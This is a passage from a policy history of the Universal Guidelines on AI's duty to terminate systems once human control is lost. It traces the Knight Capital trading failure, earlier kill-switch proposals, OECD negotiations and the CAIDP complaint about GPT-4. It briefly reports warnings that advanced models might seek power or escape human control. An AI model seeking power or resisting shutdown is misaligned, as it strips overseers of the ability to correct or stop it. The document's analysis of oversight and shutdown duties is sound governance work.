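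Taken literally, "no longer possible" describes the cases in which he thought a response would be useless. The termination obligation makes more sense if it applies once the people responsible can no longer direct or correct a system by normal means, even though they could still stop it by cruder ones. The paradox then arises only if the cruder means have also failed. How often that might happen depends on technical and legal obstacles, such as copies on other people's computers.

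### The missing duty to be able to stop

An institution can terminate a system in an emergency only if it has kept a way to do so. The termination obligation therefore presupposes a duty to keep one. Without that duty, the obligation would favor careless companies, which could plead that they had no emergency switch, over careful companies that had installed one and would have to use it.

Manheim and Homewood reached a related conclusion about supervision in general. They distinguished control, which people build in beforehand or exercise while a system runs, from oversight, which includes reviewing what it has done. Oversight can prevent a failure only if people have some means of control when they discover the problem. The water company could learn from a weekly review of the pump logs that its software had stopped following commands, but it would still need a way to stop the pumps.

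The guidelines do not explicitly require institutions to build a shutdown switch. The assessment and accountability obligation, principle five, comes close, because it requires an institution to evaluate a system's risks before deploying it. Having no way to shut down the pump software is a risk, and a substantial risk should stop the project. But an institution could carry out the assessment, decide that the risk was small and deploy the software without a switch.

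The public safety obligation, principle eight, requires "safety controls", and an emergency stop is an obvious example. However, the obligation covers only AI systems that direct or control physical devices. It would apply to the pumps but not to software that trades shares, moves money or sends e-mails. Together, the two principles give a legislator good grounds for requiring a means of shutdown, but they don't themselves require one.

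The draft lacked both the evaluation before deployment and the safety controls. The Public Voice added them in the same two weeks in which it moved the trigger for termination to a later stage. The final text therefore requires institutions to do more before anything goes wrong, but lets them wait longer to terminate a system once something does. The coalition may have intended this as a trade-off, but it did not describe it as one.

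*Bridging the intention-action gap in the Universal Guidelines on AI* (2023), an essay on putting the guidelines into practice, interprets principle twelve as including the missing duty. It recommends that organisations build remote deactivation switches, keep a fallback system, define the conditions for deactivation and appoint a team to judge the risks. The advice is sensible but goes well beyond the text of the principle.

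### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a fault in an automated system cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop the system, called SMARS, which split customers' orders for shares into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

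The fault lay in an old function called Power Peg, which was still in SMARS although Knight had stopped using it in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In late July 2012 Knight set out to install new code on its eight SMARS servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

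From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails to a group of employees. The messages mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read messages of this kind.

Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when it had finished. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any mechanism that could block further orders.

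Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the system continued to trade. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, but this spread the problem, because further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion short, meaning it didn't own the shares it sold. It eventually lost about $10 million for every minute of the incident.

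Most people today would not call SMARS AI, but the coalition's memorandum counts rule-based decision-making as part of AI. The guidelines are mainly concerned with people's rights, and it is less clear that a broker's trading losses affect those. The case is still a good test of the two wordings because we know what happened almost minute by minute.

The draft wording could have required Knight to keep SMARS switched off before the market opened. The e-mails gave the firm 89 minutes' warning. But a duty based on foresight only helps if somebody is paying attention, and nobody acted on the e-mails.

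After 9:30 Knight had lost control of the system's behaviour, so the final wording arguably applied. An engineer at 9:40 would probably have disagreed, because the team had several ideas left to try and control would still have seemed possible. The final wording has a serious weakness in that it lets an institution keep attempting repairs. At Knight, one such attempt spread the fault to seven more servers.

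The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally and should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The SEC relied on a rule that requires brokers to have adequate risk controls, so it only had to show that Knight's controls were missing or inadequate, without proving the exact minute at which Knight should have shut its system down. Regulators can also check for adequate controls before an accident, which makes a duty to be able to stop a system much easier to enforce than a duty to stop it.

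### Objections and replies

The events at Knight also show why critics could complain that the termination obligation has no threshold. Even specialists don't agree on when control is lost. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, compared definitions from AI policy and from other industries and found no common one. In car safety, for example, the term can refer to a vehicle turning away from the path its driver intended. They proposed three degrees of loss of control over AI:

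- Deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain.
- Strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The termination obligation would apply mainly to the middle category, between deviation and human extinction. In a deviation, control is usually still possible, and after extinction no institution would be left to comply. But the middle category is broad, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns against treating loss of control as binary, since people may lose part of their control and recover it.

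An institution can choose a threshold for termination before it needs one. A water company, for example, could decide to shut down its software if the software rejects more than five commands in an hour. *Bridging the intention-action gap in the Universal Guidelines on AI* notes that it is difficult to define triggers that cover every case, but incomplete triggers are still useful, just as a smoke alarm is worth installing even though it misses some fires. The greater danger is that a company will set the threshold so high that it never has to act, so a regulator should be able to review the threshold.

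The guidelines have no enforcer. The institution itself decides whether it has lost control, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it hasn't. But a regulator could hardly have acted in time at Knight, where it would have had 45 minutes to learn of the problem, understand it and issue an order. It makes sense to give the duty to whoever is closest to the system and let an authority review the decision afterwards. The coalition did not create such an authority and had no power to. It asked governments to put the guidelines into national law, and governments could add inspections and fines when they did so.

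Stopping a system can also hurt the people who depend on it, and this objection is harder to answer. If a water company shuts down its software and has nobody who can run the pumps by hand, the city may have no clean water by evening. Gruetzemacher warned that the most drastic measures against an AI system, such as shutting down the power supply, could be catastrophic. The termination obligation, as worded, makes no exception for such harm, so it would require an institution to terminate a hospital's software even in the middle of an operation.

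A supporter could reply that leaving the system running is also unsafe, since software beyond human control might poison the water. The duty also gives institutions a reason to prepare a fallback, such as trained staff and manual valves, before they come to depend on the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that redundancy can keep essential services going during a shutdown, but that extra copies of the dangerous process make it harder to interrupt. A manual backup is therefore safer than a second copy of the same software. The objection still calls for a change to the text, which should let an institution shut a system down in an orderly way when an immediate stop would put lives at risk, with a deadline so that the exception doesn't become an excuse for delay.

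Other people may also hold copies. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and anyone can then download and run it. Manheim and Homewood note that the developer generally has no oversight of such a model once others deploy it, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. If the developer terminated its own copy, thousands of others could keep running.

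The duty still has some force here, because every company or public body that deploys a copy is itself an institution and would have to terminate its own system if it lost control of it. Private individuals, however, are not institutions, and some companies will be in countries that ignore the rule. Principle twelve is therefore of little use once the weights are published, and the developer's main opportunity to prevent harm comes before then, when it should be carrying out the evaluation that principle five requires.

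Finally, the coalition did not explain what "terminate" means. It could mean any of three things for the water company:

- It could pause the software, fix the fault and start it again.
- It could withdraw the software from service but keep a copy that is not running.
- It could delete every copy it holds.

Withdrawal from service is the most reasonable reading of the duty to terminate. The institution would take the system out of use, keep a secure copy for investigators and put nothing similar into service until it could show that people were able to control it. A pause alone seems too weak, because terminating something, such as an employment contract, ordinarily means ending it rather than suspending it. Gruetzemacher's plan likewise treats containment as only the first step and requires responders to remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise the danger would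 return. Deletion goes further than the purpose of the duty requires, and it would destroy evidence that investigators need.

### Was the idea new?

The coalition called some of the principles new. The termination obligation is the most obvious one it might have meant, but several earlier texts also dealt with human control of AI or with switching it off.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference of AI researchers and others. The Human Control principle states that "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, illustrated it with a self-driving car, whose passengers may be happy to let it drive but will probably want to choose the destination. Another Asilomar principle calls for "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves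 in ways that could quickly make them more powerful or more numerous. Such measures might include a shutdown, but the text doesn't mention one, and neither principle covers what an institution should do after it has lost control.

Japan came closer in April 2016, when it hosted a meeting of G7 information and communication ministers and presented a list of proposed principles for AI research. The *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, included "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The ministers agreed to continue the discussion with the help of organisations such as the OECD.

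The Conference toward AI Network Society, a group of expert advisers, then worked out the details in its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017). The draft's comment on controllability encourages developers to consider whether countermeasures such as "system shutdown, cut-off from networks, or repairs" would be effective. This provision concerns the ability to stop a system, and its wording is cautious. The 2016 proposal referred to ensuring controllability, but under the 2017 draft developers should only "pay attention" to it. The draft also now allows other trustworthy AI systems to apply the countermeasures instead of humans. The experts stated that the guidelines were non-binding and that they did not want governments to treat them as a basis for regulation.

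The idea was already in the news in Europe. *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), a report of 12 January, described a campaign led by Mady Delvaux, a socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, for EU rules on robots. The full Parliament adopted a resolution on the subject on 16 February, by a wide majority, according to the Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

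The headline gave kill switches more prominence than the resolution did, where they appear near the end of an annex, in a model licence for robot designers. In the licence, the European Parliament (2017) advised designers to include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. The annex also contains a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, which describes the ability to undo a robot's actions as necessary for controlling it. Neither the licence nor the code would require anyone to use a kill switch.

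The coalition knew at least some of this work. Its memorandum lists the Asilomar principles and Japan's guidelines among its references, but not the Parliament's resolution. However, it dates Japan's guidelines to 2016, before the experts published their comment on shutdown.

The idea that people should be able to switch off an AI system therefore predates the coalition, which turned a design feature into a duty to act. None of these three earlier texts requires an institution to terminate a system once human control is no longer possible.

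This matters for any later claim that the guidelines influenced an official text. A government that calls for human control, an override or a kill switch could have taken the idea from Japan, the European Parliament or ordinary engineering practice. The Japanese draft of July 2017 is an especially plausible source for OECD texts, because its drafters wrote it for discussion at the OECD and the G7, almost fifteen months before the launch in Brussels. A text that required institutions to shut down systems they had lost control of would be much better evidence of the coalition's influence, particularly if it repeated the coalition's wording. Even then, two groups could have written the same rule independently, so a record of who proposed the sentence would be more convincing than the resemblance alone.

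## The campaign at the OECD, 2018–2019

### From a reference to an endorsement

The OECD began work on AI principles before the coalition did. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group to work out what the principles should cover, with a draft Recommendation to follow in 2019. The group first met in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, two weeks before The Public Voice circulated its draft guidelines. In its article *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) expected the principles to range from democratic values to operating requirements for AI systems and advice for governments.

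The unions had published their own demands in November 2017. They wanted rules to keep a human in command of AI, a right to an explanation, and compulsory simulations when developers test a system. The coalition therefore had an ally on human control, although TUAC's demands did not include a duty to shut systems down.

On 17 October CSISAC announced that it would propose the guidelines as a reference for OECD policy. This was a modest request, since officials can cite a document without following it, but the guidelines do not appear in the Recommendation that the OECD adopted the following May. In the preamble, governments cited earlier OECD instruments, the United Nations' development goals and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also acknowledged work on AI in "non-governmental fora" without naming any of it.

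On 19 November, Rotenberg spoke in Paris to the OECD's Global Strategy Group, which brings together senior officials from the member countries. According to EPIC, he urged those countries to endorse the guidelines. He reminded the officials of an earlier dispute over encryption, which justice ministries and intelligence agencies had wanted to limit. The Public Voice had brought cryptographers and legal scholars to meet the OECD's members, and the OECD later adopted guidelines on cryptography that he considered balanced. He also cited a Pew Research Center survey published three days earlier. By his account, most Americans favoured limits on the use of algorithms to assess criminal risk, screen job applicants and score people's finances.

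The termination obligation took up half a sentence of Rotenberg's speech, and he gave much more time to the ban on general-purpose scoring by governments. He warned that AI systems would become harder to control as more organisations adopted them, and that many organisations had already handed decisions to systems they did not fully understand. He used these warnings to support the ban, though they would have been a good argument for the termination obligation.

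### Who sat in the expert group

The OECD's *List of participants in the OECD Expert Group on AI* names 55 members. Thirty-one came from national governments and two from the European Commission. The business advisory committee had four members, CSISAC and the trade unions had two each, and the technical community had one. The other 13 were invited experts, including people from DeepMind, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

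CSISAC's two members were Rotenberg and its secretary, Suso Baleato. Two invited experts also came from civil society: Pam Dixon, who ran the World Privacy Forum, and Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the AI Initiative. By this count, civil society had only four of the group's 55 members, but one of them had drafted the Universal Guidelines, and the group met three more times after their publication.

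Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the expert group and the committee that would later approve the text. Two subgroups did some of the detailed work. A Mexican telecoms regulator and a Slovenian researcher led the subgroup on what AI is. Officials from the US National Science Foundation and the French research institute INRIA led the one on the life cycle of an AI system, from design to operation. The life cycle subgroup was the obvious place to discuss when an operator should take a system out of service.

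An official from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which had raised controllability at the G7, also contributed to the expert group's work. The group therefore included people familiar with both Japan's cautious idea about shutdown and the coalition's much stricter one.

The list of participants does not record what any of them proposed. The group's work appeared in a policy paper, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*. The OECD's summary of the paper highlights a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life cycle. The summary doesn't mention termination, but it is only a paragraph, too short to cover everything that 55 people discussed over four meetings. Rotenberg did put the idea to the OECD's Global Strategy Group, but neither the list nor the summary shows whether he or anyone else proposed it as text for the Recommendation.

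### Approval in March and adoption in May

The expert group met again in Paris in November 2018 and at MIT in January 2019. It held its last meeting in Dubai in February, during the World Government Summit. That meeting was meant to finish the discussion of a framework of principles, according to the World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting* (2019).

On 11 March EPIC reported that Rotenberg had called for a "bold" framework at the OECD's Going Digital Summit in Paris. He argued that the OECD was uniquely placed to encourage innovation while protecting democratic institutions and human rights. The committee on digital policy met to approve the draft Recommendation three days later, so the speech probably came too late to change much. CSISAC had had better opportunities in the expert group and in the committee's earlier discussions, which were not public.

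Dixon (2019) reports in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* that the committee approved the text at about four o'clock on Friday 15 March. She thanked CSISAC and The Public Voice for enabling her to attend. She called the final version strong and praised its protections for human rights, privacy and inclusivity. Dixon was not a neutral judge, since she had spent months helping to write the text, but her comments show that at least one civil-society member was satisfied with it.

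The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. The OECD's 36 members at the time signed up, together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to OECD (2019). The following month, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed AI principles drawn from the Recommendation. This took the OECD's work to governments outside its membership, including China and India. China would have been much less likely to accept a ban on scoring citizens, since Rotenberg had cited China as a warning.

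CSISAC's *AI Artificial Intelligence OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019), published on the day of adoption, credited civil society and The Public Voice with a "key role" in developing the principles. It also quoted a *New York Times* article from earlier that year in which Rotenberg called on the United States and other democracies to set "red lines for certain AI applications". CSISAC had an interest in claiming success, though its two seats in the expert group make some influence likely. The text of the principles is better evidence of how much of the guidelines the OECD adopted.

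### The twelve guidelines and the OECD text

The Recommendation has five principles for "AI actors", the OECD's term for those who play an active part in the life of an AI system. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on topics such as research funding and workers' skills. The table compares the 2019 version with the guidelines.

| Universal Guideline | Closest provision in the 2019 OECD text | Match |
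|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | People affected should be able to understand an outcome and, if it harms them, challenge it using information on the factors and logic behind it (1.3) | Close |
| 2. Human determination | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" (1.2) | Partial |
| 3. Identification | People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, but not necessarily who is responsible for it (1.3) | Weak |
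| 4. Fairness | Respect for non-discrimination, equality, fairness and social justice (1.2) | Close |
| 5. Assessment and accountability | Accountability for proper functioning (1.5) and continuous risk management (1.4), but no evaluation that could block deployment | Partial |
| 6. Accuracy, reliability and validity | Systems should "function appropriately" (1.4) | Weak |
| 7. Data quality | Datasets should be traceable (1.4), with no general duty to ensure their quality | Partial |
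| 8. Public safety | No unreasonable safety risk from any AI system (1.4) | Close |
| 9. Cybersecurity | Systems should be secure, and risk management should cover digital security (1.4) | Close |
| 10. No secret profiling | None, beyond general respect for privacy and data protection (1.2) | None |
| 11. No unitary scoring | None | None |
| 12. Termination | None, although the definitions mention retiring a system | None |

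The last three guidelines have no counterpart in the OECD principles. They are the ones that would make an institution give up a system or never build it. An institution can satisfy most of the others by adding something to its system, such as an explanation, a safeguard or a security check. Rotenberg had told the Global Strategy Group that civil society had red lines that nobody should cross, whatever the promised benefits, but the OECD principles do not prohibit any use of AI.

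The OECD's counterparts to the other nine guidelines are much weaker. The coalition wrote that institutions "must" do things, whereas the OECD wrote that AI actors "should". Four of the five OECD principles are also qualified by the context or the state of the art. Under the guidelines, the cleaner whose housing benefit stopped because of a fraud score has a right to know the factors and logic behind the decision. Under the OECD text, the benefits agency should give her meaningful information that is "appropriate to the context", and it could argue that its software was too complex for a fuller explanation.

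The OECD text is broader in some respects. Its AI actors include individuals, so the principles cover a programmer who runs a dangerous system at home, while the guidelines cover only institutions. The OECD's safety principle is not limited to systems that control physical devices, as the coalition's public safety obligation is. Governments also added workers' rights and the protection of the natural environment, neither of which has its own guideline.

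### Human determination

The strongest textual evidence of the coalition's influence is in the second paragraph of principle 1.2, which calls for "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination". The coalition had named its second guideline the right to human determination, while other groups mostly used different terms. TUAC wanted a human in command, the Japanese experts wrote about controllability, and the data protection commissioners referred to overall human control.

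The timing also fits, since the guidelines came out in October 2018, while the expert group, which included Rotenberg, was still working. Another delegate could have chosen the phrase independently, but that seems less likely.

The guidelines made human determination a right, but the original OECD text mentioned it only as an example of a safeguard, so an AI actor could choose a different one. The current version of the OECD text replaces the phrase with "human agency and oversight".

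The transparency principle also resembles the guidelines, since both mention the factors and the logic behind a decision. This is weaker evidence of their influence because, as the coalition acknowledged, data protection law already contained elements of this right. According to EPIC, Rotenberg had also first urged "algorithmic transparency" at an OECD forum in Japan in 2014, long before the guidelines existed. If his advocacy shaped the principle, that earlier work deserves some of the credit.

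### Safety without shutdown

Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, is where a reader would expect to find a rule about shutdown. The 2019 version has three paragraphs:

- AI systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk, in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions.
- AI actors should ensure traceability, which means keeping track of datasets, processes and decisions so that people can analyse a system's outcomes and answer questions about them.
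- AI actors should manage risks systematically and continuously in each phase of a system's life cycle. These risks include threats to privacy, digital security and safety, as well as bias.

These paragraphs can be applied to the earlier example of the water company whose software stops responding to its operators' commands. Under the first, the software should not have been able to endanger the city's water. Under the second, the company should have records that help engineers find the fault. The third is the most useful during the emergency, because a company that keeps reviewing its risks should notice that its operators are losing control.

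These paragraphs of the OECD text leave a company to decide whether a safety risk is unreasonable, and it might reasonably keep the pumps running while it looked for a repair. The termination obligation removes that choice once human control is no longer possible. The OECD text arguably already implies a duty to stop, since if software poses an unreasonable safety risk and nobody can repair it, switching it off may be the only way to follow the principle. This is a sensible reading, and a responsible company would probably act on it. The OECD evidently thought something was missing, though, since it added wording on overriding and decommissioning systems in 2024.

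The OECD's 2019 text mentions taking a system out of service only in its definition of the AI system life cycle. The definition lists four phases: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. It adds that the decision to retire a system "may occur at any point during the operation and monitoring phase", but it doesn't require retirement. An operator might retire a system because it is unsafe or because a newer one costs less, and the definition doesn't distinguish between these reasons or specify who should decide.

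### Why termination may have been left out

In its published account of how it prepared the Recommendation, the OECD does not explain why the text has no termination duty. The reasons in the table are therefore all inferences, but each has some support in documents.

| Possible reason | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | A Recommendation normally needs the agreement of all members | At least one government objected, or the drafters expected an objection |
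| Cost to industry | The preamble calls for policy that "preserves economic incentives to innovate" | Governments thought a duty to shut systems down would discourage investment |
| Flexibility | The OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field | A rule with a fixed trigger seemed too specific |
| Low priority | In 2024 the OECD linked a proposed change to principle 1.4 to recent discussions about humans losing control of AI | Few governments considered the danger urgent in 2019 |
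| Little public pressure | Rotenberg gave termination half a sentence in his November speech | Governments could omit it without losing the coalition's support |

The most convincing explanation for the lack of any wording on shutdown is that the issue was a low priority. OECD members agreed to add such wording in 2024, even though the organisation still worked by consensus and still wanted to encourage innovation. By then, the debate about AI had changed. In its report to ministers that year, the OECD noted that loss of control had been a key topic at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023.

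The need for consensus and the cost to companies better explain why governments did not accept the coalition's stricter version, under which a company could lose an entire product. Some governments may also have been reluctant to accept a duty with no exception for defence or policing, because they run AI systems themselves, but this is a guess that isn't based on any government's statement.

The argument from flexibility is weaker, because uncertainty about what a system will do is a good reason to plan for stopping it. Governments accepted in the preamble that future uses of AI and their consequences may be hard to foresee.

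Rotenberg may have argued hard for termination inside the expert group and lost. His public remarks suggest other priorities, but advocates often argue for different things in private.

### What EPIC asked for next

On 31 May 2019, nine days after the adoption, EPIC sent comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST had asked the public how the government should take part in setting standards for AI. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* lists the submission as coming from Eleni Kyriakides, EPIC's international counsel.

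EPIC, the coalition's leading member, wanted the United States to begin by implementing the OECD principles, which the country had just endorsed. It added that the agency "should go further" and adopt the Universal Guidelines as well (EPIC 2019). EPIC thus treated the OECD principles as a real achievement and a starting point. Its request for both suggests that it thought the principles lacked something important in the guidelines. However, advocacy groups nearly always ask for more, and EPIC did not single out termination as the missing piece in the summary of its comments.

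NIST was also unlikely to impose such a duty. It can help define how engineers should test an emergency stop, but it has no general power to make companies use one. Its plan for AI standards made recommendations about the government's own part in the work, according to EPIC's *NIST Publishes Plan For AI Technical Standards*. NIST called for more expertise in federal agencies, support for public and private work on standards, practical standards for trustworthy AI, strategic engagement with other countries, and research into measuring the reliability and robustness of AI systems.

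According to the log, several groups concerned with the long-term dangers of AI also wrote to NIST. The Future of Life Institute joined a submission with the Center for the Governance of AI and others, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley sent its own. These groups filed separately from EPIC. The best-known writers on loss of control had similarly been absent from the guidelines' list of signatories.

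Rotenberg continued to promote the guidelines at the OECD after the principles were in place. CSISAC's *AI Challenges Need to be Addressed* (2020) reported his remarks at the launch of the OECD's AI observatory, a website that tracks national policies. He pointed out that governments had more than a decade between the 1980 Privacy Guidelines and the modern internet, and warned that they would have less time to understand AI. He again cited the support for the Universal Guidelines and stressed fairness, accountability and transparency. He ended with a line he attributed to Thomas Edison, "What we create with our hands, we should control with our minds".

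## Advocacy beyond the OECD, 2018–2023

### Two requests for adoption

EPIC began using the guidelines three days after their launch. On 26 October 2018, it asked the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, to formally adopt them and enforce them in the AI work it supports. The NSF had invited comments on the government's AI research plan after EPIC and several scientific societies petitioned for public consultation. In its submission, EPIC addressed the NSF as an institution that funds AI, a category the coalition had added to the preamble in the last two weeks of drafting.

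EPIC also applied the termination obligation more broadly than its wording allows. The obligation covers only a loss of human control, but EPIC extended it to hiring and pay systems that an assessment has found to be unfair, invalid or discriminatory. One of its examples of biased software was Amazon's recruitment tool, but Amazon had not lost control of the tool and was able to scrap it.

Rotenberg and Kisselburgh, who had worked on the guidelines, signed the submission, so it is good evidence of what they hoped the principle would do. Under their reading, the duty would arise much more often, since biased software is more common than software nobody can control. But copying the principle word for word into law would not have that result. The fairness obligation would be a better basis for a duty to withdraw a biased system.

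EPIC also asked for research into how much autonomy suits each use of AI, and into tools to determine "loss of autonomy", by which it presumably meant loss of human control. Such tools would help with one of the principle's main weaknesses, that an institution may not know when its duty to terminate a system has begun.

In January 2019 The Public Voice urged business and political leaders at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos to adopt the guidelines. According to EPIC's *Public Voice Urges World Economic Forum to Adopt Universal Guidelines for AI* (2019), the coalition recommended them as a way to reduce bias in algorithms, make digital globalisation inclusive, promote safety in national security uses of AI and rebuild trust in institutions. EPIC's announcement does not mention termination, although national security would have been a natural place to raise it.

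The US government published EPIC's submission alongside the other responses, with a disclaimer that the responses did not represent its views. Neither the NSF nor the World Economic Forum appears on the list of endorsing organisations reproduced by the Center for AI and Digital Policy in 2023. Like the other requests, EPIC's May 2019 comments to NIST called on an institution to take on extra duties voluntarily, with no threat of consequences if it refused.

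### Soft law at the Federal Trade Commission

A complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can lead the FTC to investigate a company for unfair or deceptive practices and take action to stop them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

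The law also lets the FTC consider "established public policies" as evidence of unfairness, but not as the primary basis for its decision. A non-binding text that counts as established public policy can therefore help win a case against a company if there is other evidence of injury.

EPIC had filed such complaints before. Its *In re OpenAI* (2024) lists earlier ones, including a 2016 complaint against the toy maker Genesis Toys and a 2017 complaint about Google's tracking of purchases. In November 2019, a year after the launch of the guidelines, Rotenberg filed a complaint about HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. He requested an investigation and an injunction. CAIDP includes the complaint among the resources on its case page, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), where it also criticises the FTC for failing to act on several pending complaints about commercial AI.

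### The complaint about GPT-4

CAIDP filed its own complaint on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model that then powered the paid version of its ChatGPT chatbot. In 46 pages, CAIDP's *In the matter of OpenAI, Inc* (2023) alleged that the release was unfair and deceptive. It covered eight subjects:

- **Bias.** OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning associations about marginalised groups.
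- **Children's safety.** OpenAI had described no measures to protect children.
- **Consumer protection.** European consumer groups feared bad financial advice and unfair credit or insurance scores.
- **Cybersecurity.** OpenAI had conceded that GPT-4 could lower the cost of some steps in a cyberattack.
- **Deception.** GPT-4 made things up, and its fluency made the errors more convincing.
- **Privacy.** OpenAI had shown some users' chat histories to other users.
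- **Transparency.** OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, training data or training methods.
- **Public safety.** OpenAI had warned that more powerful models might make long-term plans or seek power.

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, which helped CAIDP argue that the company knew about the risks and released the model anyway. But a warning of possible harm is weaker evidence of injury than proof that a customer lost money. Some other evidence concerned earlier models or other companies' chatbots. CAIDP had little chance to collect better evidence in two weeks, and the law covers likely injury as well as actual injury.

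CAIDP measured GPT-4 against the FTC's own guidance on AI, the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines. It described both the OECD principles and the guidelines as established public policies. This was plausible for the principles, which the United States had endorsed, but much less so for the guidelines, which no government had signed in its own name. CAIDP drew a similar distinction at the end of the complaint, between norms the US government had formally endorsed and guidelines that experts and scientific societies had recommended.

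### Quoted but not applied

In its complaint, CAIDP quoted the termination obligation in full, together with the principles on transparency, fairness, assessment and accuracy. It mislabelled the obligation as Guideline 10, which is the ban on secret profiling, and did not mention the obligation again. CAIDP did not argue that humans had lost control of GPT-4 or that OpenAI had a duty to terminate it.

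The FTC complaint quoted Stuart Russell, the AI researcher, who thought it "inevitable that we will lose control over our future" if developers kept giving AI systems fixed objectives. However, it accepted that existential risk was outside the FTC's legal authority. The facts would not have supported termination either, because OpenAI could still withdraw features and so had control of its product. It had suspended the chat history feature after the privacy failure and had reportedly delayed GPT-4's ability to interpret images.

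CAIDP asked the FTC for these measures instead:

- a halt to further commercial deployment of GPT models
- independent assessment before any future deployment and throughout a model's life
- compliance with the FTC's guidance on AI before further deployment
- a public system for reporting incidents involving GPT-4
- a process to write baseline rules for generative AI products

CAIDP asked the FTC to use its power to order OpenAI to halt its releases until the missing safeguards were in place. The closest guideline is the fifth, on evaluation before deployment, but it does not require an outside evaluator, and OpenAI had published its own evaluation. CAIDP's demand for an independent assessment therefore went further than the guidelines.

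Control was more prominent in the open letter that Rotenberg and his colleague Merve Hickok had published ten days earlier. They wanted the FTC to "hit the pause button" and wrote that people needed to assert agency over technology "before we lose control". Their argument is closer to the coalition's draft of 9 October 2018, which covered an expected loss of control, than to the final wording.

The complaint also brought together two groups that had worked separately in 2018. CAIDP cited the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Rotenberg and Russell both signed that letter, although Russell had not signed the Universal Guidelines.

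### The outcome at the FTC

On the day CAIDP filed the complaint, the European consumer organisation BEUC, which had signed the guidelines, urged authorities in Europe to investigate ChatGPT. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) described the two moves as a coordinated pushback.

The FTC was slow to respond in public. In May, CAIDP's Christabel Randolph told the commissioners at an open meeting that the group had not received an acknowledgement. On 10 July, CAIDP sent the FTC a supplement on investigations and legal proceedings in nine other countries. Soon afterwards, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI.

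CAIDP presented this as the investigation it had requested and noted that the FTC's questions to OpenAI, which covered bias, transparency, privacy, safety and deception, closely followed its complaint. The complaint may well have helped, but the overlap does not prove that CAIDP caused the investigation, because the FTC had been publishing warnings about these subjects since 2016 and regulators elsewhere were already investigating. CAIDP's summary of the questions mentions neither the Universal Guidelines nor termination.

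CAIDP sent the FTC a second, 37-page supplement in November 2023 and urged it to issue an order. CAIDP's chronology of the case ends there, with no order or settlement. EPIC filed a separate complaint about OpenAI in October 2024. OpenAI has continued to release new models, so CAIDP's request for a halt did not succeed.

The FTC has required companies to delete models and algorithms over their treatment of people's data, rather than a loss of control. In 2021 it settled with the developer of a photo app that had allegedly deceived users about facial recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts. The company had to delete the photos and the models it had developed. In 2022 the FTC required another company to destroy improperly collected children's data and any algorithms derived from it. These orders went further than taking a system out of service. CAIDP listed both cases on its website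 but did not specifically ask for GPT-4's deletion.

### How CAIDP scores governments

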